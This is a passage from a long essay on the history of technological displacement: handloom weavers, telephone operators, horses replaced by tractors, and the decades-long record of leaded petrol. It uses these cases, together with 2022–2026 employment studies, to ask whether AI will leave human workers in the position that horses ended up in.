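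Mokyr and colleagues call the disappearance of the old trades "by and large a one-generation affair", but concede that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the gains in productivity. They therefore agree with Acemoglu and Johnson about most of the facts and differ mainly in emphasis. Acemoglu and Johnson think workers began to share more widely in the gains around 1850, when a weaver who was thirty in 1806 would have been seventy-four.

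### When wages follow productivity

These decades count against the ITIF's argument that competition passes the gains from machinery on to everyone. Competition made cotton cloth cheaper, but clothing was a small part of what workers bought, and cotton workers' wages stagnated or fell.

Acemoglu and Johnson explain this by distinguishing average from marginal productivity. An employer decides whether to hire based on how much one more worker would add to output, which can fall even as average output per worker rises. Suppose ten people with machines produce as much as a hundred did by hand. Average output per worker is ten times higher, but an eleventh person may add almost nothing if there is no machine left for them to operate.

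They argue that productivity gains reach workers if the technology also creates new tasks for people, or if other industries that benefit from it hire enough of those it displaces. Even then, workers need enough power to claim a share. Before 1832, fewer than one British man in ten could vote and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Factory owners also reportedly agreed not to hire people who had quit another local employer. Conditions improved from the 1830s and especially after 1850. Railways and heavy industry needed new kinds of workers, more men gained the vote, and trade unions became stronger.

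Because these changes overlapped, the British record cannot show how much each contributed, which leaves it unclear what the case is a precedent for. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers* presents several reforms as lessons England learned from the weavers' collapse and the hardship of workers generally. They include seats in Parliament for industrial cities and the 1833 Factory Act, which restricted child labour and sent inspectors to enforce the rules. If such reforms were part of how Britain adapted, later workers did well partly because people had acted on earlier complaints.

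### The telephone operators

The American telephone system provides cleaner evidence because cities switched to automatic equipment at different times. In 1920 about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators, who connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Most worked for AT&T, then the country's largest private employer. As the network grew, switchboards became too complicated and expensive to run by hand, so AT&T began installing equipment that callers controlled with a dial.

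Each exchange switched from operators to dialling in a few minutes, after two or three years of preparation. Large cities switched first, but otherwise the timing was often a matter of chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing as a natural experiment. They collected the dates from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and studied 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920. Of these, 261 had switched by 1940. They compared changes in young women's employment after a city switched with changes over the same years in cities of similar size that had not.

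After the switch, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent and did not recover. Yet women who came of age after the switch were about as likely to have a job as those who came before. About 40 per cent of women aged 16 to 25 worked, and the best estimate is that the switch raised this share by 0.03 percentage points, even though it removed operator jobs equal to 0.66 per cent of the age group. The margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, so although Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of an overall loss, they cannot firmly rule out one as large as the number of operator jobs removed.

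Offices and restaurants provided most of the replacement jobs. Women in their early twenties often became typists or secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, while those under 21 more often took lower-paid restaurant work.

The new jobs arose differently from those in cotton spinning. Cheaper or better telephone service can't explain them, because charges usually rose after the switch and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. An example would be a doctor hiring a first stenographer to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross infer that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. They saw no clear fall in wages, though their limited wage data can't rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

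The women who already worked as operators did worse. To follow them, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find each woman in two censuses ten years apart, which is difficult if she married and changed her surname. They used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where users, often descendants, attach census records to a person's page, and traced 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

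Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than if it had not. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The switch made women of all ages who still had jobs about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Few had found other work in the telephone industry.

A government survey published in 1933 covered 78 women who had lost their jobs in two of these cities. Telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find work for the women. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries. The other 27 were not working, some perhaps by choice. Many of those who found jobs had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

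Adjustment also depended on local conditions. It was weaker in manufacturing cities, where factories mostly employed men and there may have been less new office work for women. In the cities where the Great Depression was most severe at its start, young women's employment fell after the switch. New work seems to appear more readily when employers are already hiring.

Even in better times, operators were fairly easy to absorb into other jobs. AT&T's records show turnover of up to 40 per cent a year, so many of the women would soon have left anyway, and office work was expanding quickly. If another machine had taken over typing and filing in the same years, the operators would have lost one of their main routes into other work, much as the weavers had when spinning was mechanised.

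### Which warnings were right

Whether the warnings were right depends on what they predicted.

| Prediction | Handloom weavers | Telephone operators |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting mass unemployment | Wrong | Wrong |
| No work for the next generation | Wrong | Probably wrong, except where the Depression was worst |
| Lasting losses for people already in the trade | Right | Right for many, especially those over 25 |
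| Decades before workers share the gains | Right for cotton workers, disputed for the whole country | Too little wage data to tell |

The claim that "we adapted" is true of employment as a whole and of later generations, but false of most handloom weavers and many operators. These cases are therefore good evidence only against a prediction that a similar machine will cause permanent mass unemployment. The weavers correctly told Parliament that they were sinking into poverty. Parliament investigated repeatedly but did not stop the decline, so theirs was a missed warning, even though the prediction of lasting mass unemployment was a false alarm.

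Total employment can recover while the people who lost their jobs do not, because new workers replace them. In 1935 Ewan Clague, an American labour economist, expected machines to keep displacing people faster than employers could rehire them. In a passage that Mokyr and colleagues quote, he predicted that in time "the surplus of older workers will be eliminated by age and death".

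## Horses and tractors, and whether AI puts workers in the same position

The generation after the weavers and the telephone operators found other work, but horses never recovered their place in the economy. For most of the nineteenth century, people who predicted that machines would make horses unnecessary were wrong, and each new invention that failed to replace horses added to the evidence against them. Then engines took over nearly all of the horses' work. People who expect AI to do the same to human workers often cite this case as a precedent that held for generations and then failed.

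### Canals, railways and the demand for horses

On the canals that spread through England from about 1750, one horse could tow about fifty times as much cargo as it could pull in a cart. Overall demand for horses still held steady or grew, because cheap transport encouraged people to send much more cargo. Some observers had concluded that carriers would soon need far fewer horses, and they would have been right if the amount of cargo had stayed the same. Economists call this error the lump of labour fallacy, the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do.

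Railways threatened horses more directly because locomotives needed none. In 1831 the owner of one coach service predicted "annihilation", which was accurate for coaches that competed with trains. Twenty-nine coaches ran daily between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one in 1833. But trains could not leave their rails, so passengers and goods still needed horses to get to and from the station. According to the historian F. M. L. Thompson, the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

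American horse numbers grew even faster, though sources count the animals differently. *You are not a horse*, by the economist Brian Albrecht (2026), gives 4.3 million horses in 1840, 27.3 million in 1920 and roughly 3 million in 1960, but the last figure covers only horses and mules on farms. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, by Brynjolfsson and McAfee (*Foreign Affairs*, 2015), gives more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, six times as many as in 1840, and 3 million horses in 1960. By either count, between 85 and 90 per cent of the animals had gone by 1960.

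Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagine an economist of the early 1900s who dismisses fears for the horse as the "lump of equine labor fallacy". Sixty years of data would have supported this economist, but the data came from machines that replaced horses in some tasks and left them others, so it gave little evidence of what would happen when a machine could do all of them.

### How the tractor caught up

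Petrol engines also took time to replace horses. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode traced the change on American farms in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). The petrol tractors of the 1900s were huge and modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough, harrow and drive other machinery by a belt, but they could not work among growing crops or power the equipment they towed. In 1915 the manufacturer International Harvester still assured farmers in a sales booklet that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs.

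Engineers then removed these limits one at a time. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could cultivate between rows of growing crops, and one of the first that could power the implements behind it. Rubber tyres let tractors travel between scattered fields and made them useful for hauling, which farmers had left to horses. The change still took decades. In 1940 most American farms had horses or mules but no tractor, 19 per cent had both, and only 5 per cent had a tractor but no horses or mules. By 1950 the country's horse population was 70 per cent below its peak.

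The booklet was right about the tractors of 1915, but it was wrong to say "always", which implied that tractors would never overcome their limitations.

The decline would not have looked dramatic from one year to the next. About 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from farms in 1940, but federally inspected plants slaughtered only 19,000 of them. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a machine, partly out of affection. So horse numbers probably fell mainly because farmers did not replace animals that died, although slaughter became more common later in the decade.

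### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Some economists think nothing similar could happen to people. Mokyr and colleagues call it "nonsensical" to imagine that robots could have both an absolute and a comparative advantage over humans in every activity. A machine has an absolute advantage in a task if it does the task better than a person, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less other work to do the task than a person would. No machine can have a comparative advantage in everything, so Mokyr and colleagues expect most workers will still have something useful to do.

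The first half of this is true by logic, but it was equally true of horses. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but ploughing an acre with it means forgoing 10 ton-miles of hauling, while ploughing an acre with the horse means forgoing only 5. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

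Now suppose a farmer has one tractor, must plough 3 acres a day and can sell any hauling capacity left over.

| Arrangement | Acres ploughed | Ton-miles left to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor alone | 3 | 20 |
| Tractor, with the horse hauling | 3 | 25 |
| Tractor, with the horse ploughing 1 acre | 3 | 30 |

The horse is most useful at the plough, where it adds 10 ton-miles of hauling a day. If hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in $1 a day. The farmer should keep it if its upkeep is 80 cents a day, but not if it is $1.20. Comparative advantage determines which job the farmer should give the horse, but not whether that job covers its upkeep. If more tractors push the price of hauling down to 5 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in only 50 cents a day, even though it works as well as before.

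Tractors made horses cheaper to feed, because farming became more efficient and there were fewer animals to feed. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Olmstead and Rhode found that adjustments of this kind slowed the switch to tractors, but they did not stop it. Feed was only part of the cost of a horse, which also needed a stable, a vet and much of the farmer's time, and tractors did little to make those cheaper.

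Workers need enough income to live, just as horses needed upkeep. AI could make many goods cheaper without making land or housing cheaper, so pay could still fall below the cost of living. Most workers also need equipment, and employers will compare buying better tools for them with buying machines that work without them. Comparative advantage therefore makes it likely that people will always have a task they are relatively good at, but it does not guarantee that the task will pay enough to live on.

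### Leontief's forecast

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, compared workers with horses several times between the 1960s and the 1980s. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), an article based on his testimony to Congress, he used the horse to show how output per worker, a common statistic, can be misleading. If the harvest stays the same while farmers replace horses with tractors, output per horse rises every year until the last horse is gone. Output per worker can likewise rise while employers need fewer workers.

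Leontief accepted that machines had not caused mass unemployment before. He attributed this to workers taking part of the gains as free time. The average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, which withdrew millions of hours of labour from the market. Then the fall stopped, and in 1977 the normal week was still 41.8 hours. Technology kept advancing, so he expected unemployment to rise now that shorter hours no longer offset the labour it saved.

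In *Scientific American* in 1982, Wassily Leontief also argued that past experience was no longer a reliable guide, because earlier machines had replaced muscle, but computers were taking over the functions of the human nervous system, in services as well as factories. He pointed out that American unemployment had been rising from one business cycle to the next. It passed 10 per cent in the month his article appeared.

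Unemployment then fell, and was 5.5 per cent or lower in several later periods. Median real wages grew, though slowly. Leontief's warning was wrong as a forecast for the decades after 1982, and most economists came to treat the horse comparison as discredited.

But he had made two claims. The first was that computers had already begun to make workers unnecessary, and forty years of fairly full employment are strong evidence against it. The second was that if machines could do nearly everything workers do at a lower cost, the demand for workers would fall as the demand for horses had. The decades after 1982 barely test the second claim because no computer of the time could do most of what an office worker did.

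Anyone can repeat this defence after every failed forecast, so a forecaster has to say in advance what a general substitute would be able to do. An observer of American farming in 1915 could have listed those abilities by asking farmers why they still kept horses. The answers would have included cultivating row crops and hauling, and the observer could then have watched tractors take over each task. Leontief gave no comparable list, and his failure is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a general substitute has arrived.

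He was also less fatalistic than his reputation suggests. He wrote that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote, and he wanted governments to shorten the working week while supporting family incomes. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can revolt and can own capital, including the machines that replace them. Alaska, for example, pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend ($1,884 in 2014) from a fund built on oil revenue. Capital would not currently protect most people, since the poorer half of the population owns little more than 5 per cent of total wealth in most societies. All of these differences affect whether people without work would have an income, but they do not make it more likely that people will have work.

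### Whether spending will still reach workers

People also differ from horses in that they decide what the economy produces, and the strongest case that they will keep their jobs rests on this difference. Albrecht argues that when AI makes something cheaper, customers will spend the money they save on something else, and some of it will reach a human worker somewhere in the supply chain, such as the farmer, lorry driver or barista behind a cup of coffee. Demand for human labour would vanish only if customers spent every dollar on products that no person had helped to make, ship or sell.

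The past supports him so far. As factories made goods cheaper, Americans moved their spending to health care, education and restaurants. About two-thirds of consumer spending now goes to services, where workers receive a larger share of the income. Industries that buy a lot of software also pay a larger share of their income to workers (67 per cent) than industries that buy little (55 per cent).

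Albrecht then offers a lower bound. Suppose that AI removes human labour entirely from activities that make up 85 per cent of spending. If the other 15 per cent goes to things such as elder care, surgery and live performance, and if at least 30 per cent of their cost is human labour, then labour's share of all spending is at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5 per cent.

He correctly stresses that a smaller share of a much larger economy could still mean higher pay. But if labour's share is about 60 per cent today and falls to 4.5 per cent, the economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold to keep total pay level. That would take about 130 years at 2 per cent growth a year, or 27 years at 10 per cent.

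The bound also rests on the assumption that 15 per cent of spending will stay with work that people do, which is what the two sides disagree about. Zero is also the wrong standard for the comparison, because by Albrecht's definition even horses did not suffer a collapse. About a tenth of them were still in the American economy in 1960, and some work today in racing and pony rides. Albrecht's arithmetic does not exclude an 85 per cent fall in the demand for human labour, which would be a catastrophe for people who live on their wages.

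Horses had another sector to go to for most of the nineteenth century, contrary to what Albrecht says. Local haulage employed more of them than the railways displaced. They ran out of work because motor vehicles later took over local haulage too, much as the mechanisation of spinning had deprived weavers of an alternative.

The economist Philip Trammell thinks that the work left for people will shrink too. His paper *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, as Albrecht summarises it, describes four pressures. AI will keep inventing new products that compete with human ones. Concertgoers will give up an evening of better AI entertainment. Rich people will pay for other scarce things, such as beachfront land. And as machines get cheaper to make, a growing share of spending can go into building more of them. Trammell compares human services with original Coca-Cola, which many people still like,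 but whose share of the American market for fizzy drinks fell from half to less than a fifth as competitors offered more alternatives.

Albrecht replies with two kinds of evidence. Research on why economies shift towards services attributes more than three-quarters of the change to rising incomes rather than changing prices, which suggests that richer people want services for their own sake. In experiments, people valued a human-made artwork 44 per cent more if others could not have it, and an AI-made one 21 per cent more.

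The first finding doesn't show that people would pay extra for a human if a machine were as good, because when families became richer in the twentieth century and bought more medical care and schooling, only people could supply them. The art experiments compare humans with machines, so they are more relevant, but a premium on one kind of luxury reveals little about how much of their income people would spend on human work in general. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue more persuasively that in some services, such as sport, theatre and counselling, the other person is much of what customers pay for. Nobody knows how large that part of the economy could become.

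David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, argued in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) that AI could let people without elite training do some of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other experts. His example is the nurse practitioner, who uses extra training and good information tools to do work that once required a physician. Autor presents this as something employers and governments could choose to bring about, not as a forecast. This outcome also requires that a person with AI do the job better than AI alone, by enough to justify the person's wage.

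In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Donghyun Suh rank the tasks that people do by complexity and model what happens as machines take over increasingly complex ones. If there are always enough harder tasks for people to move on to, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before that point if automation outpaces investment. The model distinguishes these cases but cannot show which one describes the real world.

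### What has happened to jobs since 2022

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have looked for changes in employment, especially among young people. They rank occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or assist with, and compare the most exposed occupations with the least exposed.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US records from the payroll company ADP on firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues), an October 2026 post for France's central bank, uses French administrative records of hires and departures. The French figures in the table come from Le Monde Informatique's report on the research, *IA générative*. Canada's statistics agency used its labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026, as described in CityNews' *Little evidence AI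 is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

| Country and measure | More exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| United States: employment, ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| France: permanent hires, ages 21–29, November 2022 to March 2026 | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada: hiring rate, ages 15–29, mid-2022 to mid-2026 | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

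In the American figures, employment of young people in exposed occupations is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. There is no comparable gap among workers over 25, and total employment in the sample grew by 6 per cent. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do those tasks.

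In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the same research, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. But exposed and less exposed occupations also diverged at times before ChatGPT was released, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

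The most serious doubt concerns education. Before any adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates reduces the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Employers may have cut back on young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be especially good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

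*You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper based on employers' administrative records, gives the American result some support. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, again mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

The French figures amount to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year. That does not mean 75,000 fewer jobs, because employers have fewer posts to fill when fewer people leave. Departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23 per cent among young people in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

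In Canada, by contrast, hiring of young people fell by about a sixth in occupations with low exposure to AI and by only about a sixteenth in those where AI could more easily replace them. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the economists who did the study, told the Canadian Press that tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth make AI's effect hard to isolate. He also warned against reading too much into the fall in hiring for jobs that involve a lot of coding, where the rate dropped from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent. That rate had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. However, the Canadian age group is wide enough to include teenagers in their first jobs, so it could hide a fall among recent graduates like the one in the American data.

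Taken together, the studies make it fairly likely that American and French employers are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, and that AI is part of the reason. None of them shows a fall in overall employment.

### Why both sides can accept these figures

Someone who argues from precedent would generally expect a new machine to take over some tasks and hurt a particular group while the rest of the economy keeps growing. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that new jobs made up for the lost ones in earlier technological revolutions. But it concludes that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect, because too little time has passed and firms have adopted AI only modestly.

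Someone who thinks workers are in the position of horses would expect much the same at this stage. Tractors also did only a few tasks at first, and farmers cut the number of horses largely by not replacing them. Employers now seem to be cutting entry-level jobs in a similar way, by not filling them.

Evidence that we would expect under both arguments does little to favour either. Suppose that small effects by 2026 had a 90 per cent chance if AI resembles earlier machines and an 80 per cent chance if it resembles the tractor. Someone who first thought the two equally likely, and then saw small effects, should raise the probability of the first from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.7). These percentages are invented, but any similar pair would give a similar result.

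When telephone exchanges switched to dialling, the existing operators suffered, but the next generation of young women found other jobs. With AI the pattern has differed so far, as experienced workers have kept their jobs and newcomers have had more difficulty. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the jobs that young people lost in exposed ones, but young people's total employment still fell by about 2 per cent while that of every older group rose. If the telephone precedent holds, this shortfall should close as employers find new work for young people. If it keeps growing through a period of strong demand, or spreads to older workers and to occupations where people use AI as an aid, the precedent will look much weaker.

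Pay would also be informative. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have so far adjusted how many young people they employ, not their basic pay. Displaced workers who find new jobs at similar wages would resemble the telephone operators who became secretaries. If they could find work only at wages that kept falling relative to the cost of living, they would be closer to the horse in the worked example.

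To test Albrecht's argument against Trammell's, economists would need to track what people buy when a good AI alternative exists. If the share of income that people spend on human teachers, carers or therapists does not fall as the machines improve and get cheaper, workers do have a refuge in such jobs. Surveys of firms cannot measure this, though they give some idea of what managers intend. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French firms, surveyed in early 2026, expected AI to moderately reduce their employment over the next three years.

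The horse case also suggests tracking both employment figures and what the machines can do. The number of American horses was still rising when the first petrol tractors went on sale, and a count taken in 1915 would have given farmers no reason to expect the decline that followed. The shrinking list of jobs for which a farmer still needed a horse was better evidence. For AI, that list consists largely of work that requires physical presence or direct human contact, which the French researchers rate as the least exposed. Many of the people who can't find office work will have to look for this kind of work.

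## Leaded petrol: decades of mistaken reassurance

In the 1920s, people defended leaded petrol by citing its record, which was too short to reveal much. Motorists had burned it for about two years without obvious harm to the public. The scientists who had warned against it were right, but Americans went on burning it for another sixty years.

Engines of the time "knocked" if engineers raised the compression enough to get much more power. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors (GM) found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. According to Kovarik (2005), a penny's worth treated a gallon. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. GM, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold it through a company called Ethyl, a name that avoided the word "lead".

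Warnings about leaded petrol began before it went on sale. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, quote a letter that the chemist William Mansfield Clark sent to the US Public Health Service in October 1922, predicting that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. One official proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. The Surgeon General, who headed the Service, then asked the manufacturers about the danger. Midgley replied that they had no experimental data, but he was confident that nobody would be able to detect lead in the average street.

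### The refinery deaths and the 1925 conference

In October 1924, workers making concentrated tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Of 49 workers, five died and 35 others had severe symptoms. Men had also died at plants in Ohio and southern New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol.

The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines published experiments in which animals had breathed exhaust from leaded petrol. It concluded that the danger to the public was "seemingly remote". GM had paid for the research, and the contract gave Ethyl the right to approve the results before publication. Critics, including Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and a leading American authority on lead poisoning, noted that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

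Drivers bought a mixture with only about one part tetraethyl lead in 1,300, so the deaths did not show that the fuel itself was dangerous. The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925 to discuss the risk to the public. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) record what both sides said.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets and used it to estimate how much lead people would inhale. He calculated that a car burning leaded petrol would emit about 1 milligram of lead with every 0.8 litres of carbon monoxide. A person breathes 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air in ten hours. If one part in 10,000 is carbon monoxide, that air contains about 0.45 litres of the gas, and so about half a milligram of lead. Henderson cited an estimate that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause lead poisoning.

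His figure was probably much too high. It implies at least 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air, but Philadelphia's air in 1977 contained only 1.3 to 1.6, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency. Air beside a busy road would have contained more lead than the city's average, and Henderson admitted that some lead would stick in the exhaust system, but these two factors hardly explain the whole difference.

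He was much more accurate about how the harm would develop. A month before the conference, in a speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Hamilton thought employers might control the danger inside a factory, but asked the conference, "how are you going to control the whole country?"

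### Kehoe's rule

Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health told the conference that 27 months of public use should have been long enough to reveal some poisonings. Few people there knew that Ethyl also employed him as a consultant. Henry Vaughan, the president of the American Public Health Association, added that nothing in the health statistics of large cities would justify a ban.

Robert Kehoe, a young physician at the University of Cincinnati who advised Ethyl, proposed the principle that prevailed. He promised that the company would stop distributing leaded petrol at once if anyone showed "that an actual hazard exists". Until then, he said, people should not abandon such a useful product because of opinions. Later writers called this the Kehoe rule. A doctor who had treated the Bayway workers proposed the opposite, that the company should withhold the fuel until someone had proved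 it was not poisonous.

Kehoe's rule had some justification, because nobody can prove that a substance is completely harmless, and a government that demanded such proof would have to ban even unleaded petrol. But the rule could protect the public only if somebody kept testing for harm with methods that could detect it, and if someone other than the seller decided when the evidence was sufficient.

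Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had about seven months, and its researchers examined 252 people in Dayton and Cincinnati, mostly drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported that there were at present "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol. It also warned that, with longer use, even the slight build-up of lead it had observed might cause chronic disease, and it urged the government to continue the research with public money.

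The government never paid for the research, and Kehoe argued that industry should do so instead. Sales resumed in June 1926. GM, DuPont and Ethyl gave $130,000 to found the Kettering Laboratory in Cincinnati, which Kehoe directed. He also became Ethyl's medical director. The preface to a Kettering Laboratory report on people it had examined in 1927 and 1929 states that Ethyl paid for the work. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) points out that Kehoe boasted in 1966 that manufacturers and distributors of lead additives had financed most of the research on lead in the general population.

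The problem was that almost nobody besides Kehoe studied the health effects of leaded petrol for about forty years, so his mistakes went uncorrected. His industry funding did not in itself make his results false.

### How the studies missed the harm

Kehoe had already made one of these mistakes with guinea pigs. He put leaded petrol on the skin of some and left others untreated, but he found almost as much lead in the untreated animals as in the treated ones. He realised that he had housed them all in a room where the company stored returned cans of tetraethyl lead, and he told the conference that the dust had spoiled the experiment. Henderson replied that he expected lead to spread in exactly this way.

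Kehoe did not recognise the same problem in his studies of people. He compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same Dayton plant who did not, found lead in both groups, and concluded that it was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that the second group had also been exposed, he tested villagers outside Mexico City, far from heavy traffic. They had lead in their bodies too, but they cooked and ate from pottery that contained it. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, says that Kehoe found lead in the dishes and dismissed it.

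Kehoe concluded from other experiments, in which volunteers took in measured amounts of lead, that the body usually comes to excrete as much lead as it absorbs. He also believed that lead was harmless below a threshold. In 1966 he told the US Senate that doctors had not found lead poisoning in young children with less than 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. He used "poisoning" to mean recognisable illness, so children below his threshold could still have had damage that doctors were unable to see in an individual patient.

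If lead lowered every child's IQ by 5 points, no doctor could tell by examining one child, and most parents would never know. But IQ scores average 100, with a standard deviation of 15, so the share of children scoring below 70 would rise from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent, or about 25,000 more in every million. The share scoring above 130 would fall from 2.3 to 1.0 per cent.

Hayhurst's 27 months were also weak evidence because doctors would have missed many cases of even ordinary poisoning. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* quotes Henderson's view that 999 out of 1,000 physicians would fail to recognise lead poisoning in someone who had inhaled the metal.

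Hayhurst treated the lack of evidence of harm as evidence that leaded petrol was harmless. A study that finds no harm is stronger evidence of safety if it was likely to detect any harm that existed. Suppose someone thinks a product is equally likely to be harmful or safe. If a study with a 10 per cent chance of detecting real harm finds none, the probability of harm should fall only from 50 to 47 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.9). If the study had a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, the probability should fall to 9 per cent (0.1 ÷ 1.1). A seven-month study of working adults had very little chance of detecting a slow effect on children, and repeating similar studies for decades would not have helped much.

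### Patterson and Needleman

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, made the first effective challenge. While measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, he found that lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory to keep it out. He then studied the contamination itself, using Greenland ice, ancient mummies and tuna from deep in the Pacific.

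In a 1965 paper, Patterson estimated that typical Americans carried at least 100 times as much lead as they would have without industry. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre. The cities of his time had more than 1 microgram, about 2,000 times as much. Kehoe had been right that ordinary people had lead in their bodies, which some of his critics in 1925 had denied. But Patterson showed that the typical amount was far above the natural one, so the people Kehoe had used for comparison were contaminated too.

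Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that everyone could see its faults. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the biology. Patterson was working outside his field, and although his measurements did not prove that typical levels of lead caused illness, they removed the main reason for assuming that those levels were safe.

The physician Herbert Needleman looked for the harm directly. He collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children because lead accumulates in bones and teeth, while blood mainly shows recent exposure. In 1979 he reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored about 5 points lower on intelligence tests, on average. The lead industry dismissed the difference as small and attacked him personally. A study of this kind cannot by itself rule out that other differences between the children's families caused the lower scores,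 but later studies found similar effects at much lower levels of lead.

### The phase-out and the damage

American regulators began to act before Needleman published. In 1970 GM announced it would fit its cars with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust but stop working if the fuel contains lead. Leaded petrol would therefore have lost much of its market even if it had been harmless.

The US Environmental Protection Agency also wanted a health-based limit. When it proposed one in February 1972, it held that the law did not require irrefutable evidence of harm, as *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* explains. This clearly broke with Kehoe's rule. The manufacturers sued, and in 1976 an appeals court upheld the regulation, saying that precautionary action should come before the harm it was meant to prevent.

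| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1923 | Leaded petrol goes on sale in the United States |
| 1973 | American regulators order a gradual reduction in lead |
| 1986 | Leaded petrol is off the American market |
| 2000 | Bans cover most of Europe |
| 2021 | Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, runs out in July |

UNEP (2021), the United Nations' environment programme, announced the worldwide end of leaded petrol that August.

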